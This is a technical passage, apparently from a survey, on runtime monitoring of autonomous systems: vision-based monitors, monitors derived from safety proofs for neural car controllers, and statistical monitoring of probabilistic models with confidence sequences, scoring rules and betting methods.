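- The aircraft should reach the end of the runway within 4 to 5 minutes.

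The time limits matter because the controller can correct a brief error in the network's output. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) reports that the monitor would raise too many false alarms if it didn't tolerate short, infrequent dropouts. The paper also includes a rule that the network's outputs must not stay constant for long. Such a rule could catch the frozen position sensor from an earlier section, which the control envelope missed.

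To find suitable limits, the researchers tested the system in the X-Plane flight simulator. A statistical program chose the conditions for each run, concentrating on those near the boundary between success and failure. A run counted as successful only if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centre line. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet.

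The tests also showed when the network failed. Its training images all came from 9 a.m. Images from earlier in the morning were darker, and by 3 p.m. the system effectively stopped working because the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway. A rule in the monitor therefore lets the system run only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. Dirt on the lens was harmless in most places but dangerous in a few, such as near the horizon. The researchers mapped the dangerous areas so that the monitor wouldn't raise an alarm at every speck. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so another rule switches to it when dirt covers one of the mapped areas.

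These tests are good evidence of where the network fails and how to turn that knowledge into rules. They don't show how well the monitor works, because neither paper reports how many failures it caught or how many false alarms it raised. The rules also have a weakness. One forbids the aircraft to be far to the right of the centre line and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds, but the monitor gets both the position and the heading from the network it is supposed to check. If the network mistakes the edge of a shadow for the centre line, the monitor may receive estimates that put the aircraft on course when it isn't.

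### Rules about what a camera sees

Many rules for robots can't be checked by comparing a simple signal with a limit. To check "Don't drop the object before reaching the box", a monitor must recognise from images whether the robot is holding something. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images so that similar scenes get similar lists. An engineer supplies reference images of, say, an empty gripper. The statement "the gripper is empty" counts as true if the current image's embedding is close enough to that of at least one reference image.

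In one example, the rule is that the gripper must always be empty, and the limit on the distance is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and then 0.427. The robustness of "always" is the smallest margin below the limit, about −0.02. The violation occurs in the last frame, where the gripper has grasped the object.

Kapoor and colleagues first tested the method on 100 runs of a simulated car whose true positions they knew. They scored it with F1, which combines recall (the share of real events that the monitor detects) with precision (the share of reported events that are real). Rules about reaching or avoiding places scored between 0.80 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect. A more cautious limit raised the recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, so about one report in five was false. The cautious limit has a statistical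 guarantee on recall, which applies only if new runs resemble those used to set the limit.

On recordings of real robots, the average F1 score was 0.813, compared with 0.390 for a small vision-language model that judged the same images. The monitor got the order of the phases right in four of five episodes and got it wrong in the fifth, where different phases looked alike. Five episodes is a small test, and the recordings were demonstrations of tasks, not runs of a learned controller.

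Violations can also help improve a learned controller. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Zikelic and Henzinger (2025) collect situations where a monitor detects a neural controller breaking a rule and use them as new training data. This made the controllers safer in two control tasks.

### When the trace is incomplete or wrong

A monitor can apply a rule correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the trace is wrong, for example because a reading is late. Suppose a monitor compares two speed sensors while a car slows from 2.3 to 0.9 m/s in half a second. If one reading is half a second old, the sensors can appear to disagree by 1.4 m/s although both work. Schwenger explains that engineers using RTLola must choose between waiting until both sensors report at the same moment and using the latest value of each, which may be old.

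If a reading is missing, the monitor can consider every value it might have had. Suppose a warning arrives at 0.5 s, the brake reading for 1.0 s is lost, and the car isn't braking at 1.5 s. The car obeyed the rule only if it braked at 1.0 s, so the monitor should report "unknown". This differs from "undecided" because the deadline has passed, so nothing the car does next will settle the question.

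A model of the plant may let the monitor reach a verdict. If the position readings show that the car kept its full speed between 1.0 and 1.5 s, it can't have braked at 1.0 s, and the rule is violated. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, makes this precise. The monitor gives a verdict only if that verdict holds in every run of the system's model that fits the observations. Whether a rule is monitorable then depends on what the monitor can observe as well as on the formula.

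Robustness can be used in a similar way to test whether a verdict holds despite sensor error. In the car's trace above, the distance rule had a robustness of 0.05 m. If the position sensor is accurate to 3 cm, the true value lies between 0.02 and 0.08 m, so the car obeyed the rule. If the sensor is accurate only to 6 cm, the true value could be from −0.01 to 0.11 m, so the verdict should be "unknown".

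No data sheet gives the accuracy of values estimated from camera images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate robustness from images and use a separate set of examples to bound its error. They compare two designs in a test with a pedestrian crossing. The first estimates current values, such as a distance, and combines them over time. The second directly estimates the robustness of each part of the rule that covers a period of time. The first gave tighter bounds over short periods, but the second gave bounds up to four times tighter over long ones.

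Such a bound doesn't help if the network misses the obstacle altogether and the monitor treats the lack of a detection as evidence that the road is clear. The trace then contains no warning, so the car satisfies "brake within one second of a warning" even if it hits the obstacle. The rule would be more useful if the warning came from a separate sensor, such as radar. Engineers can also compare sensors with each other. In one of Schwenger's examples, the monitor checks whether two speed readings differ by too much three times in a row. If they do, rules that depend on speed should return "unknown" until it is clear which sensor is right.

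It also helps to count the warnings, because a sudden fall in their number may mean that the network has stopped seeing obstacles.

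## Deriving a monitor from a proved model: a neural car controller

A car can obey all its hand-written rules, such as "brake within one second of a warning", and still crash, because one second may be too long at high speed. ModelPlex, the method from the first section, starts from a safety proof instead. Engineers model the controller and the plant, prove that the model never becomes unsafe, and have a theorem prover derive a formula that a monitor can evaluate at every step. As long as the formula holds, the proof also applies to the real run.

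### Writing the model and proving it safe

The model is a program in which some lines are differential equations. For the car that approaches a wall, with p, v and T as before, it looks like this:

```
repeat any number of times:
    v := any number
    check that p + Tv > 0
    t := 0
    let p change at rate v and t at rate 1, while t ≤ T
```

The last line is the plant, and the three lines above it are the controller. "Any number" means the proof has to cover every choice. A failed check discards the run, so the only runs left are those where the controller stays within its control envelope. The plant may stop at any moment up to T because the controller may decide early.

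The first section mentioned a proof that p then stays above 0. That proof has to cover infinitely many runs of any length, so in the theorem prover, KeYmaera X, it relies on an invariant, a condition J with three properties:

- J holds at the start.
- If J holds before one round of the loop, it holds after that round.
- Whenever J holds, the system is safe.

For this car, the invariant J is just p > 0. A car that needs time to brake requires a stronger invariant, because it can still be 1 m from a wall when a collision is already unavoidable.

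### From the model to a formula

The safety proof covers every run of the model. The monitor's task is easier: it checks whether some run of the model could have produced the observed step. If so, the step was safe, because every run of the model is safe.

Write p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ for the values after a step. The controller monitor comes from the three controller lines alone:

```
1. Some run of the controller ends with p = p⁺, v = v⁺ and t = t⁺.
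2. There is a v with p + Tv > 0, p = p⁺, v = v⁺ and 0 = t⁺.
3. p + Tv⁺ > 0  and  p⁺ = p  and  t⁺ = 0
```

Line 2 replaces each instruction with its effect. Line 3 removes "there is a v", since the only candidate is v⁺. The prover justifies every such step with an axiom of its logic, so it produces a proof along with the finished formula. The condition p⁺ = p is needed to catch a controller that overwrites the stored position.

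The model monitor comes from the controller and the plant together. Applying the same steps to the whole loop body gives:

```
p + Tv⁺ > 0  and  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T  and  p⁺ = p + t⁺v⁺
```

If the car starts at 2 m and drives at −2.3 m/s for 0.5 s, this formula holds for a final position of 0.85 m and fails for 0.80 m. It also fails for the stalled computer in the first section, which took 0.6 s to decide, because t⁺ is greater than T.

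The equation for p⁺ is stricter than safety requires. The proof needs only that a car driving towards the wall ends no closer to it than p + Tv⁺, so a looser monitor could accept any value from 0.85 to 2 m. That would allow for wheel slip, which makes the car cover less ground. Mitsch and Platzer show how to build such monitors from the facts that a safety proof actually uses. These monitors also help when the differential equations have no exact solution to compare with.

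### What holds while the monitors hold

If the invariant J holds before a step and the step satisfies the model monitor, J also holds after it, so the same argument applies to the next step.

A failed controller monitor check doesn't break this chain if the system replaces the bad action with a permitted one before the plant moves. Mitsch and Platzer prove that J still holds afterwards in that case. There is no such guarantee after a failed model monitor check, because their theorem for this case covers only a fallback that steps in at the moment the deviation begins, and a monitor that compares readings detects the deviation later.

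The monitors also receive data only when the sensors report, so a car that touched the wall and rolled back between two readings could pass every check. Mitsch and Platzer's bound on the plant's deviation from the model therefore has to apply between readings too.

### From a formula to machine code

The formulas use exact real numbers, but computers round. Near the edge of the envelope, rounding could turn a slightly negative p + Tv into a positive number, and the monitor would approve a command that reaches the wall. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool chain that accounts for rounding. The generated program computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, and it can use the fallback controller whenever the bounds are too wide to tell whether the monitor's condition holds. Switching to the fallback is always permitted, so imprecise arithmetic makes the system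 more cautious without making it unsafe.

The program runs both monitors in a loop around the untrusted controller, and a compiler that has been proved correct translates this loop into machine code. Users must still trust an arithmetic solver, the cores of two more theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code) and whatever stops the untrusted controller from writing to the monitor's memory.

A derived monitor inherits the simplifications of its model. Bohrer and colleagues model a ground robot that has top speed V and decides at least every ε seconds. The model lets the robot drive only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is at least εV. If V is 1 m/s and ε is 0.5 s, a robot 0.4 m from an obstacle has to stop, although it could safely move forward at 0.1 m/s. The rule p + Tv > 0 would allow that movement because it uses the chosen speed instead of the top speed.

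### The condition for following another car

Prebet and colleagues applied these methods to a 2025 case study in which a neural network drives a car on a simulated highway. They considered one lane and two cars, each of length L. The network chooses an action for its car at least once every T seconds, while the other car may speed up or brake at any time.

Suppose that the network's car is behind, at position x and speed v, and that its brakes can always slow it by at least b. The car ahead is at position y with speed w, and may brake as hard as B. A car that brakes at a constant rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the invariant is:

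```
x + L ≤ y   and   x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B)
```

In words, the cars don't overlap now, and they still wouldn't if both braked to a stop, the one ahead as hard as possible and the one behind with only its guaranteed braking. An action is safe if the car can carry it out for T seconds and then still stop in time. For an acceleration a, this adds (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT) to the distance that the car needs. (If the car would come to a stop within the T seconds, the condition uses its stopping point directly.)

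Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, L is 5 m, b is 5 m/s², B is 8 m/s² and T is 1 s. The car ahead needs at least 25 m to stop, which gives these limits:

| Action | Distance the car behind needs | y − x must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 40 m | 20 m |
| Keep the same speed | 60 m | 40 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 85 m | 65 m |

At 50 m, the monitor therefore lets the car brake or keep its speed but not accelerate. The condition for driving in front of another car is almost the same. To an observer moving at the speed limit, a slower car that accelerates appears to be braking to a halt, so the same reasoning applies.

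KeYmaera X checked all the proofs in about three minutes. They guarantee that a controller that obeys the condition never collides, however long the trip, if the cars behave as modelled. But the network outputs scores for "brake", "idle" and "accelerate" instead of an acceleration, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second model that includes these scores and proved that the first model can do everything the second can.

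### Two ways to use the monitor

If the network chooses an unsafe action, the simplest response is to override it with the fallback, here braking, as VeriPhy does. Justified speculative control, which Nathan Fulton and Platzer proposed in 2018, instead takes the network's most probable action that passes the monitor. If the cars are 50 m apart and the network gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.6, "idle" 0.3 and "brake" 0.1, VeriPhy brakes and justified speculative control idles.

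The two also react differently when the plant departs from the model. VeriPhy reports the violation. Justified speculative control stops checking actions and lets the network do as it likes, because the proof no longer gives any reason to prefer one action to another. (A later section covers other ways of switching between controllers.)

Prebet and colleagues tested both in 1,000 simulated runs in which the car ahead made an emergency stop and the network's car had only its weakest guaranteed brakes:

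| Controller | Runs with a crash | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Network with VeriPhy | 0% | 16.47 |
| Network with justified speculative control | 0% | 16.47 |

The reward is the score that the network was trained to maximise. In this test, avoiding crashes did not reduce the reward, and the more flexible method scored no higher than plain braking. Justified speculative control idled in 6.3% of steps and VeriPhy in none.

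Every run contained an emergency, so the 99.6% does not estimate how often the network would crash in ordinary traffic. The runs also started only in states that satisfied the invariant, where braking could still prevent a crash. The proof does not cover runs that start in other states. The experiment used a Python version of VeriPhy, without the verified arithmetic and compilation.

### No crashes in testing, thousands in verification

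Prebet and colleagues trace the network's failures to the simulator's normal traffic, in which it had performed flawlessly. The simulated drivers follow a model designed for studying congestion and rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond when they did. In the simulator, the network also always had full braking power, although the specification allows for less, and it started from a narrow range of situations.

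A second, smaller network was trained under harsher conditions. At each decision, another car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of training runs began in states that satisfied the invariant. In 1,000 test runs with a hard-braking car ahead, this network had no crashes and a mean reward of 16.08.

They then used the method from the first section to check in advance whether the network's action satisfies the controller monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant. After 1.9 hours, the verification tool had found 11,059 regions of states containing violations. Simulations started from one example per region produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with a hard-braking car ahead.

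Both results can be true. If a network crashed in 0.3% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no crash in 1,000 runs. The test runs also came from situations the simulator tends to generate, while the verification tool searched all the states the proof covers, however unlikely. The number of regions doesn't measure risk. The first network had more of them (14,917), but they led to only 538 crashes in normal traffic.

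The monitor would therefore be useful even with the second network, while the verification results show developers which situations are missing from the training.

### When the simulator and the model disagree

The study's two references for the same highway, the proved model and the simulator, differed in several ways. Prebet and colleagues call this the model-to-simulation gap, by analogy with the better-known gap between simulation and reality.

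The first mismatch between the written specification and the simulator was the meaning of "brake". In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore responds to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. A monitor that compared only the names of actions would accept this as the safest choice. The networks supplied with the case study used these actions, so the proofs didn't apply to them, and the team trained its own networks to control acceleration directly.

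The simulated cars also departed from the model's equations so often that the full model monitor would have switched off justified speculative control in most situations. The team replaced it with a looser check that tests only whether the current state satisfies the invariant. Even then, they had to widen the permitted speed range because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the limit.

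This weakens the guarantee. The looser check confirms that the car is in a safe state now, but the next state is guaranteed to be safe only if the plant obeys the model, and nothing checks that any more. Prebet and colleagues describe crash avoidance as provable, which is true for the modelled highway, but the 0% crash rate in the simulator is a test result, though a strong one.

A third disagreement came to light because some crashes contradicted the proof. Of the second network's crashes, 181 in normal traffic and 40 behind a hard-braking car still happened when the researchers made the car brake at once, although the proof shows that braking is always enough in these states. The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, a standard approximation that treats speed as constant during each short time step. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s should stop after 40 m, but the simplest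 form of this method gives 41 m with ten steps per second and 40.1 m with a hundred. A car 40.5 m from a stationary obstacle would therefore hit it only in the coarser simulation. When the team used smaller steps, these crashes disappeared, while almost all of those caused by the network's actions remained.

Prebet and colleagues treated the model as right and the simulator as wrong throughout, but they point out that this won't always be justified. It clearly was for the integration step, since the extra metre comes from the simulator's arithmetic and not from any assumption about cars. The correct meaning of "brake" depends on what the real car does, and here the written specification settled it. But if the car had a cruise control with a button that lowers the target speed, the simulator would be accurate, and someone would have to rewrite the model and prove it again.

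As for traffic, the simulator's calm drivers may well be more typical than the model's worst case, but a safety proof has to cover the rare driver who brakes hard. Their conclusion that the simulator, as supplied, is no reliable basis for training safe networks seems fair. It doesn't follow that the model describes a real highway, because the study compared neither reference with real driving. (A later section covers how to test a reference.)

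### Inexact sensors and brakes

In the highway model, the car measures all positions and speeds exactly. If the sensors are inexact, the monitor accepts a reading when at least one possible true position is consistent with it, as in the first section, but the controller must choose an action that is safe for every true position consistent with the reading.

If the sensor is accurate to 3 cm, the car measured at 2 m from the wall may be at 1.97 m. The next reading may also be 3 cm too low, and it would then be consistent with a position another 3 cm lower. To keep every position consistent with that reading above 0, the controller has to aim for at least 6 cm, so its limit is −3.82 m/s instead of −4 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the controller keeps such a margin, a monitor can guarantee safety up to the current reading by comparing only the latest two readings.

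Such a monitor detects slow changes poorly, though. If the sensor error is at most Δ, the true value can drift by up to 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction over n steps without an alarm. For a 3 cm error and 100 steps, that is about 6 m. In one of the paper's examples, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, and the model assumes this speed is constant. The speed begins to drift at the sixth time step, but the two-reading monitor raises no alarm until the eighth, when a single change exceeds 2Δ. A monitor that keeps a running range of possible true values, like the one in an earlier section, can detect the drift sooner.

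In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors on the water tank, about 6% of the steps that passed were actually violations. Accounting for sensor error also makes the monitor more complicated. For an obstacle-avoiding robot, the formula had 10,980 operators, although a computer still evaluates it quickly because the prover has done the difficult reasoning in advance.

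The car needs a similar margin for weak brakes. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, prove that a robot is safe if it plans for the highest speed consistent with its sensor reading, or for the weakest braking possible on a slippery floor. In the highway example, the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the speed reading may be 1 m/s too low, the car should allow 44.1 m. If the brakes may deliver only 80% of their force, it should allow 50 m.

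Each margin makes the monitor stricter, and enough of them could leave the robot unable to move. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove that a robot on a straight path without obstacles can reach its destination while following the rules. The proof assumes that the destination area is large enough for the robot to stop in, given its approach speed and reaction time.

### Learning with a monitor, and with a doubtful model

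Engineers can add the monitor after training or also use it during training, and Platzer describes the trade-off between the two. Adding it afterwards is simpler, but the network then runs in conditions it didn't encounter in training, because the monitor can override its actions. If the monitor is there from the start, the network gets immediate feedback on a bad decision, rather than a later crash that any of many earlier actions could have caused. In experiments this made learning much faster. However, the network may come to depend on the monitor, and it never learns what to do outside the permitted actions unless it can also explore them in simulation.

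All this assumes the model is right. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Fulton and Platzer, deals with the case where engineers have several plausible models and don't know which is correct. In Platzer's summary, the system takes only actions that pass the monitors of all remaining models, and discards any model whose predictions fail.

Suppose the car by the wall either moves exactly as commanded or, because of a fault, 25% faster. At 2 m, the first model permits commanded velocities down to −4 m/s and the second down to −3.2 m/s, so the car must obey the stricter limit. If it is commanded to drive at −2 m/s for half a second, the first model predicts a position of 1.00 m and the second 0.75 m. A reading of 1.01 m from a sensor accurate to 3 cm rules out the second model, so the car can then use the first model's wider limits.

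The car can also choose its actions to learn more. At −0.1 m/s, the two predictions would differ by only about 1 cm, too little for the same sensor to distinguish them. Platzer reports that the method converges to the true model with probability 1 when the experiments are well chosen.

The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models is correct. If the fault actually made the car 50% faster, both monitors would approve a first command of −3.1 m/s, and the car would be about 0.3 m beyond the wall before either model had made a wrong prediction. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) extends this line of work with a safety proof that contains parameters and a monitor that adapts.

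## Checking probabilistic predictions against single observations

In the last example, a single reading of 1.01 m ruled out a model that predicted 0.75 m, because the sensor could be wrong by at most 3 cm. If the sensor error instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 cm, that reading would be extremely unlikely under the model, but still possible. One observation refutes a probabilistic reference only if the reference gives that outcome, and everything close to it, a probability of zero. Any other outcome is only evidence, and a monitor usually has to combine evidence from many steps before it is strong enough to act on.

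Even a probability of zero can be hard to establish. A simulator that draws random outcomes doesn't list their probabilities, and an outcome that never appeared in 1,000 simulated runs may still have a probability of up to about 0.3%.

### Random controllers and random plants

A learned controller may assign each action a probability and then sample one. A monitor can still check exactly whether the sampled action is within a control envelope, regardless of how probable the action was.

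It takes more information to check whether the network chooses actions as often as a reference driver does. The reference driver in the first section picks −2.3 m/s one time in twenty. If engineers can read the network's probabilities, they can see at once whether it gives −2.3 m/s a probability of 5% or 30%. If they see only the chosen actions, about 15 draws in the same situation will usually distinguish 30% from 5%, but distinguishing 6% from 5% takes about 3,000. A moving car seldom meets the same situation twice, so engineers would have to feed one recorded observation to the network again and again. (If they logged the random draws, as in the section on lockstep, they don't need statistics at all.)

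When the plant is random, as with a car on a real road, nobody can look up the probability of wheel slip or replay the same half-second 3,000 times to estimate it. The monitor sees one outcome, and by the next step the car is in a different state with a different predicted distribution.

### The size of each error

The classical test uses the residual, the difference between the observation and the prediction. In the first section's example, the simulator predicts 0.85 m with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, so a reading of 0.80 m is unremarkable. A reading of 0.60 m would be five standard deviations away. A car that matched the reference perfectly would miss by that much about once in 1.7 million steps, or once in ten days of non-stop driving at two steps a second, so this reading alone justifies an alarm.

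The limit has to lie somewhere in between. A common rule flags readings so extreme that a correct model would produce them only 5% of the time, which here means anything outside 0.75 to 0.95 m. Over 1,000 steps, or a little more than eight minutes, a correct model then causes about 50 false alarms. To reduce the chance of any false alarm in those 1,000 steps to 5%, the monitor would have to accept errors of up to about four standard deviations, so any reading from 0.65 to 1.05 m would pass.

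That limit would almost never catch a car that rolls 2 cm too far on every step. The average residual reveals such a bias, as the running total of differences did earlier. After 100 steps, the average for a correct model should be within 1 cm of zero 95% of the time, so an average of 2 cm suggests a bias.

But this figure is for a single check of the average, at step 100. A monitor that checks after every step could raise a false alarm each time. With the 5% rule, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks and 37% after 100, and keeps rising towards certainty. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe the same problem in companies' online experiments, where people watch the results as they arrive but use statistics meant for a single check.

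Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the difference from ordinary intervals lies in the position of "for all t". An ordinary 95% interval is right with probability 95% at each step t taken separately. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% probability that the intervals are right at all steps t. For independent errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, one such sequence is:

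```
average after t steps  ±  1.7 s √( (log log 2t + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) / t )
```

Here α is the chance that at least one interval misses the true value. For the car, with α = 5% and t = 100, the interval extends 2 cm either side of the average, about twice as wide as for a single check planned in advance. So a car that always rolls 2 cm too far would typically trigger an alarm after about 100 steps, or 50 seconds.

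An average of residuals can't reveal every kind of error. If the true standard deviation is 0.10 m instead of the predicted 0.05 m, the residuals still average zero. And some outcomes aren't numbers, such as whether a pedestrian waits or steps off the kerb.

### Scoring a whole distribution

A scoring rule avoids both problems by turning a predicted distribution and an observed outcome into a single number. One common rule is the Brier score:

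```
Brier score = sum over all possible outcomes of (predicted probability − a)²
              where a = 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others
```

It ranges from 0, for a confident prediction that came true, to 2, for a confident prediction of the wrong outcome.

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 on every toss. One that gives heads a probability of 0.8 scores 0.08 on heads and 1.28 on tails, for an average of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. No other prediction has a lower average. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the true probabilities always give the best expected score. The absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome is not proper. Under that rule, the true probability of 0.8 averages 0.32 for this coin, while an overconfident prediction of 1.0 averages 0.20.

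The expected Brier score is the best possible score plus the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. For the coin, this is 0.32 + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.50.

### Alignment monitoring

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, combine a scoring rule with a confidence sequence. "Alignment" here means that a model's predictions agree with the system's behaviour. The monitor works like this:

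```
t = 0, mean = 0, V = 0
at each step:
    y = the model's predicted distribution for the next state
    x = the next state, once observed
    s = score(y, x)
    t = t + 1
    V = V + (s − mean)²
    mean = ((t − 1) × mean + s) / t
    N = max(1, V)
    g = 2 log(π(1 + log N)/√6) + log(2/δ)
    ε = ( √(2.13 N g + 1.76 r² g²) + 1.33 r g ) / t
    report the interval from mean − ε to mean + ε
```

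Here r is the range of possible scores, which is 2 for the Brier score, and δ is the allowed error probability. V measures how much the scores vary, so steadier scores give narrower intervals. The published formula has log N where this one has 1 + log N, so it takes the logarithm of zero when N is 1.

The monitor estimates the average expected score, which is the average that the predictions so far would earn if each step's outcome could be drawn many times. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval the monitor ever reports contains this value. The guarantee requires bounded scores and predictions made before the outcomes, but not independent steps or a plant that behaves the same way throughout. It applies only to the predictions already made, not to the next one.

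After 1,000 tosses of the biased coin, with δ = 5%, the interval for the 0.5 model is about 0.50 ± 0.02. That score alone doesn't show whether the model is good, because the best possible score is 0.50 for a fair coin but 0.32 for this one. Henzinger and colleagues therefore added a differential monitor, which scores two models on the same outcomes and tracks the average difference. It selects one model when the whole interval for that difference lies above or below zero.

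Small differences between forecasters take many observations to detect. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021), the source of the method, compared win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 baseball games. It took about 10,000 games to establish that the betting odds were better on average. Choe and Ramdas test the average because an alternative test, of whether one forecaster is at least as good in every game, can show only that the other did better at some point, which is usually to be expected.

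### Results on benchmark models

Henzinger and colleagues tested the differential monitor on eight Markov chains from the benchmark suite of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models. A Markov chain gives, for each state, the probability of each possible next state. For every chain they made two faulty models, one with small random noise in its probabilities and one inverted so that unlikely transitions became likely. They compared each faulty model with the true chain, with a mixture of the true chain and guesswork, and with two kinds of uniform guess. They ran each of the 64 comparisons five times, for up to 1,000 steps per run.

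The monitor reached a decision in 60 of the 64 comparisons, after 29 to 562 observations on average. The inverted models lost every comparison, even against blind guessing, within an average of 78 observations. All four undecided comparisons involved noisy models, and three of them compared a noisy model with the true chain. Each update took about 0.2 milliseconds on a laptop when the prediction covered 10 possible outcomes, and 0.26 milliseconds when it covered a million.

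These results are encouraging for a car that makes two decisions a second, since 562 observations take less than five minutes. But the faults affected states throughout each chain, and an error confined to one rarely visited state would take much longer to find.

### How an average hides a dangerous error

If a reference gives a pedestrian a 0.1% chance of entering the road at each step when the true chance is 1%, this tenfold underestimate raises the expected Brier score by only 0.009² + 0.009² = 0.00016. A harmless error, such as putting the chance of a gust from the left at 50% when it is 60%, raises it by 0.02, over 100 times as much. The differential monitor would need about 400,000 steps, more than two days of driving, to show that a model with the true 1% predicts better. Counting the pedestrians who enter the road would reveal the problem within 1,000 steps, because there would be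 about ten where the reference predicts one.

Henzinger and colleagues address this with a weighted monitor, in which users decide how much each prediction and each outcome matters. In one of their examples, a model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave. The real system can make two transitions that the model rules out, one between safe states and one out of the group towards danger. Either transition refutes the model, but only the second undermines the conclusion that the system is safe. In this example, transitions out of the group have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0.05. In an example run, the weighted monitor distinguished the model from the real system sooner than the unweighted one did.

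Weights can also keep a monitor from flagging irrelevant errors. In another example, a model of bank loans has the right approval rates for two groups of applicants but the wrong rates at which each group applies. The ordinary monitor flags this error but the weighted one does not, which is correct if the question is whether approvals are fair. Both examples are very small. Users also have to choose the weights themselves, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to derive them from a safety property.

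### Betting against the reference

A monitor can also look for a specific kind of error by placing imaginary bets against the reference. It starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it at each step on a bet whose expected payoff, according to the reference, is at most 1 per unit staked. If the reference is right, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

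To test whether a coin is fair, the monitor might multiply its money by 1.6 on heads and by 0.4 on tails. These average to 1, so with a fair coin the monitor neither gains nor loses money on average. Seven heads in a row would turn 1 unit into about 27. If the coin really lands heads 80% of the time, this bet typically reaches 20 units after about 16 tosses, whereas the differential monitor needs about 550 to rank the 0.8 model above the 0.5 model. The bet is faster because its multipliers are based on the correct alternative, 80% heads. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the fair-coin reference is still wrong, but the same bet steadily loses money, so a practical monitor has to learn what to bet on.

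### References that give a range of probabilities

Engineers seldom know a plant's exact probabilities, and estimates from finite data are always slightly off, so a monitor with enough data would almost certainly reject any single estimated model. An interval model gives a range for each probability. The plant's probabilities may take any values within these ranges and may change at every step. This combines probability with the free choice described in an earlier section, and a range from 0 to 1 leaves that choice completely open.

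*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting method to models that permit a set of probability distributions. A bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution in the set. In the paper's example, an agent moves left or right along a row of cells. In the model, it reaches the cell it aims for with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise slips the other way. In reality, a wind from the left makes moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%.

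While the agent tries to move right, the monitor might multiply its money by 1.1 if the agent ends up on the right and by 0.4 if it slips left. The highest expected payoff that the model permits is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1, so the bet is fair. In the wind, the monitor's money reaches 20 units after about 67 steps. A riskier bet would have a higher expected payoff if it paid nothing after a slip, but the monitor would then lose all its money at the first slip. If the agent ever jumps two cells, which the model rules out, the monitor raises an alarm at once.

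Kurečka and colleagues prove that restricting a monitor to bets costs nothing in principle for models of this kind. For any monitor with a limit on false alarms, there is a betting monitor with the same limit that raises its alarm at least as early on every run. In practice, the speed depends on what the monitor uses to choose its bets. In a row of 13 cells, with an agent that tries to move left 90% of the time, the average times to an alarm were:

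| What the monitor bases its bets on | Steps until the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true effect of the wind, known in advance | 130 |
| The positions of the current and next cells | 350 |
| Only how probable the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and action | 2,100 |

The last monitor has to learn about the wind separately in each cell. The third learns quickly but misses the wind if the agent moves left and right equally often. Slips then occur on 5% of moves in one direction and 45% in the other, which averages to 25%, the middle of the model's range. The average Brier score for a prediction of 25% is 0.375, the same as if that prediction were right for every move. The monitor that uses positions can still detect the wind, because it can bet on the right-hand cell whichever way the agent tries to move.

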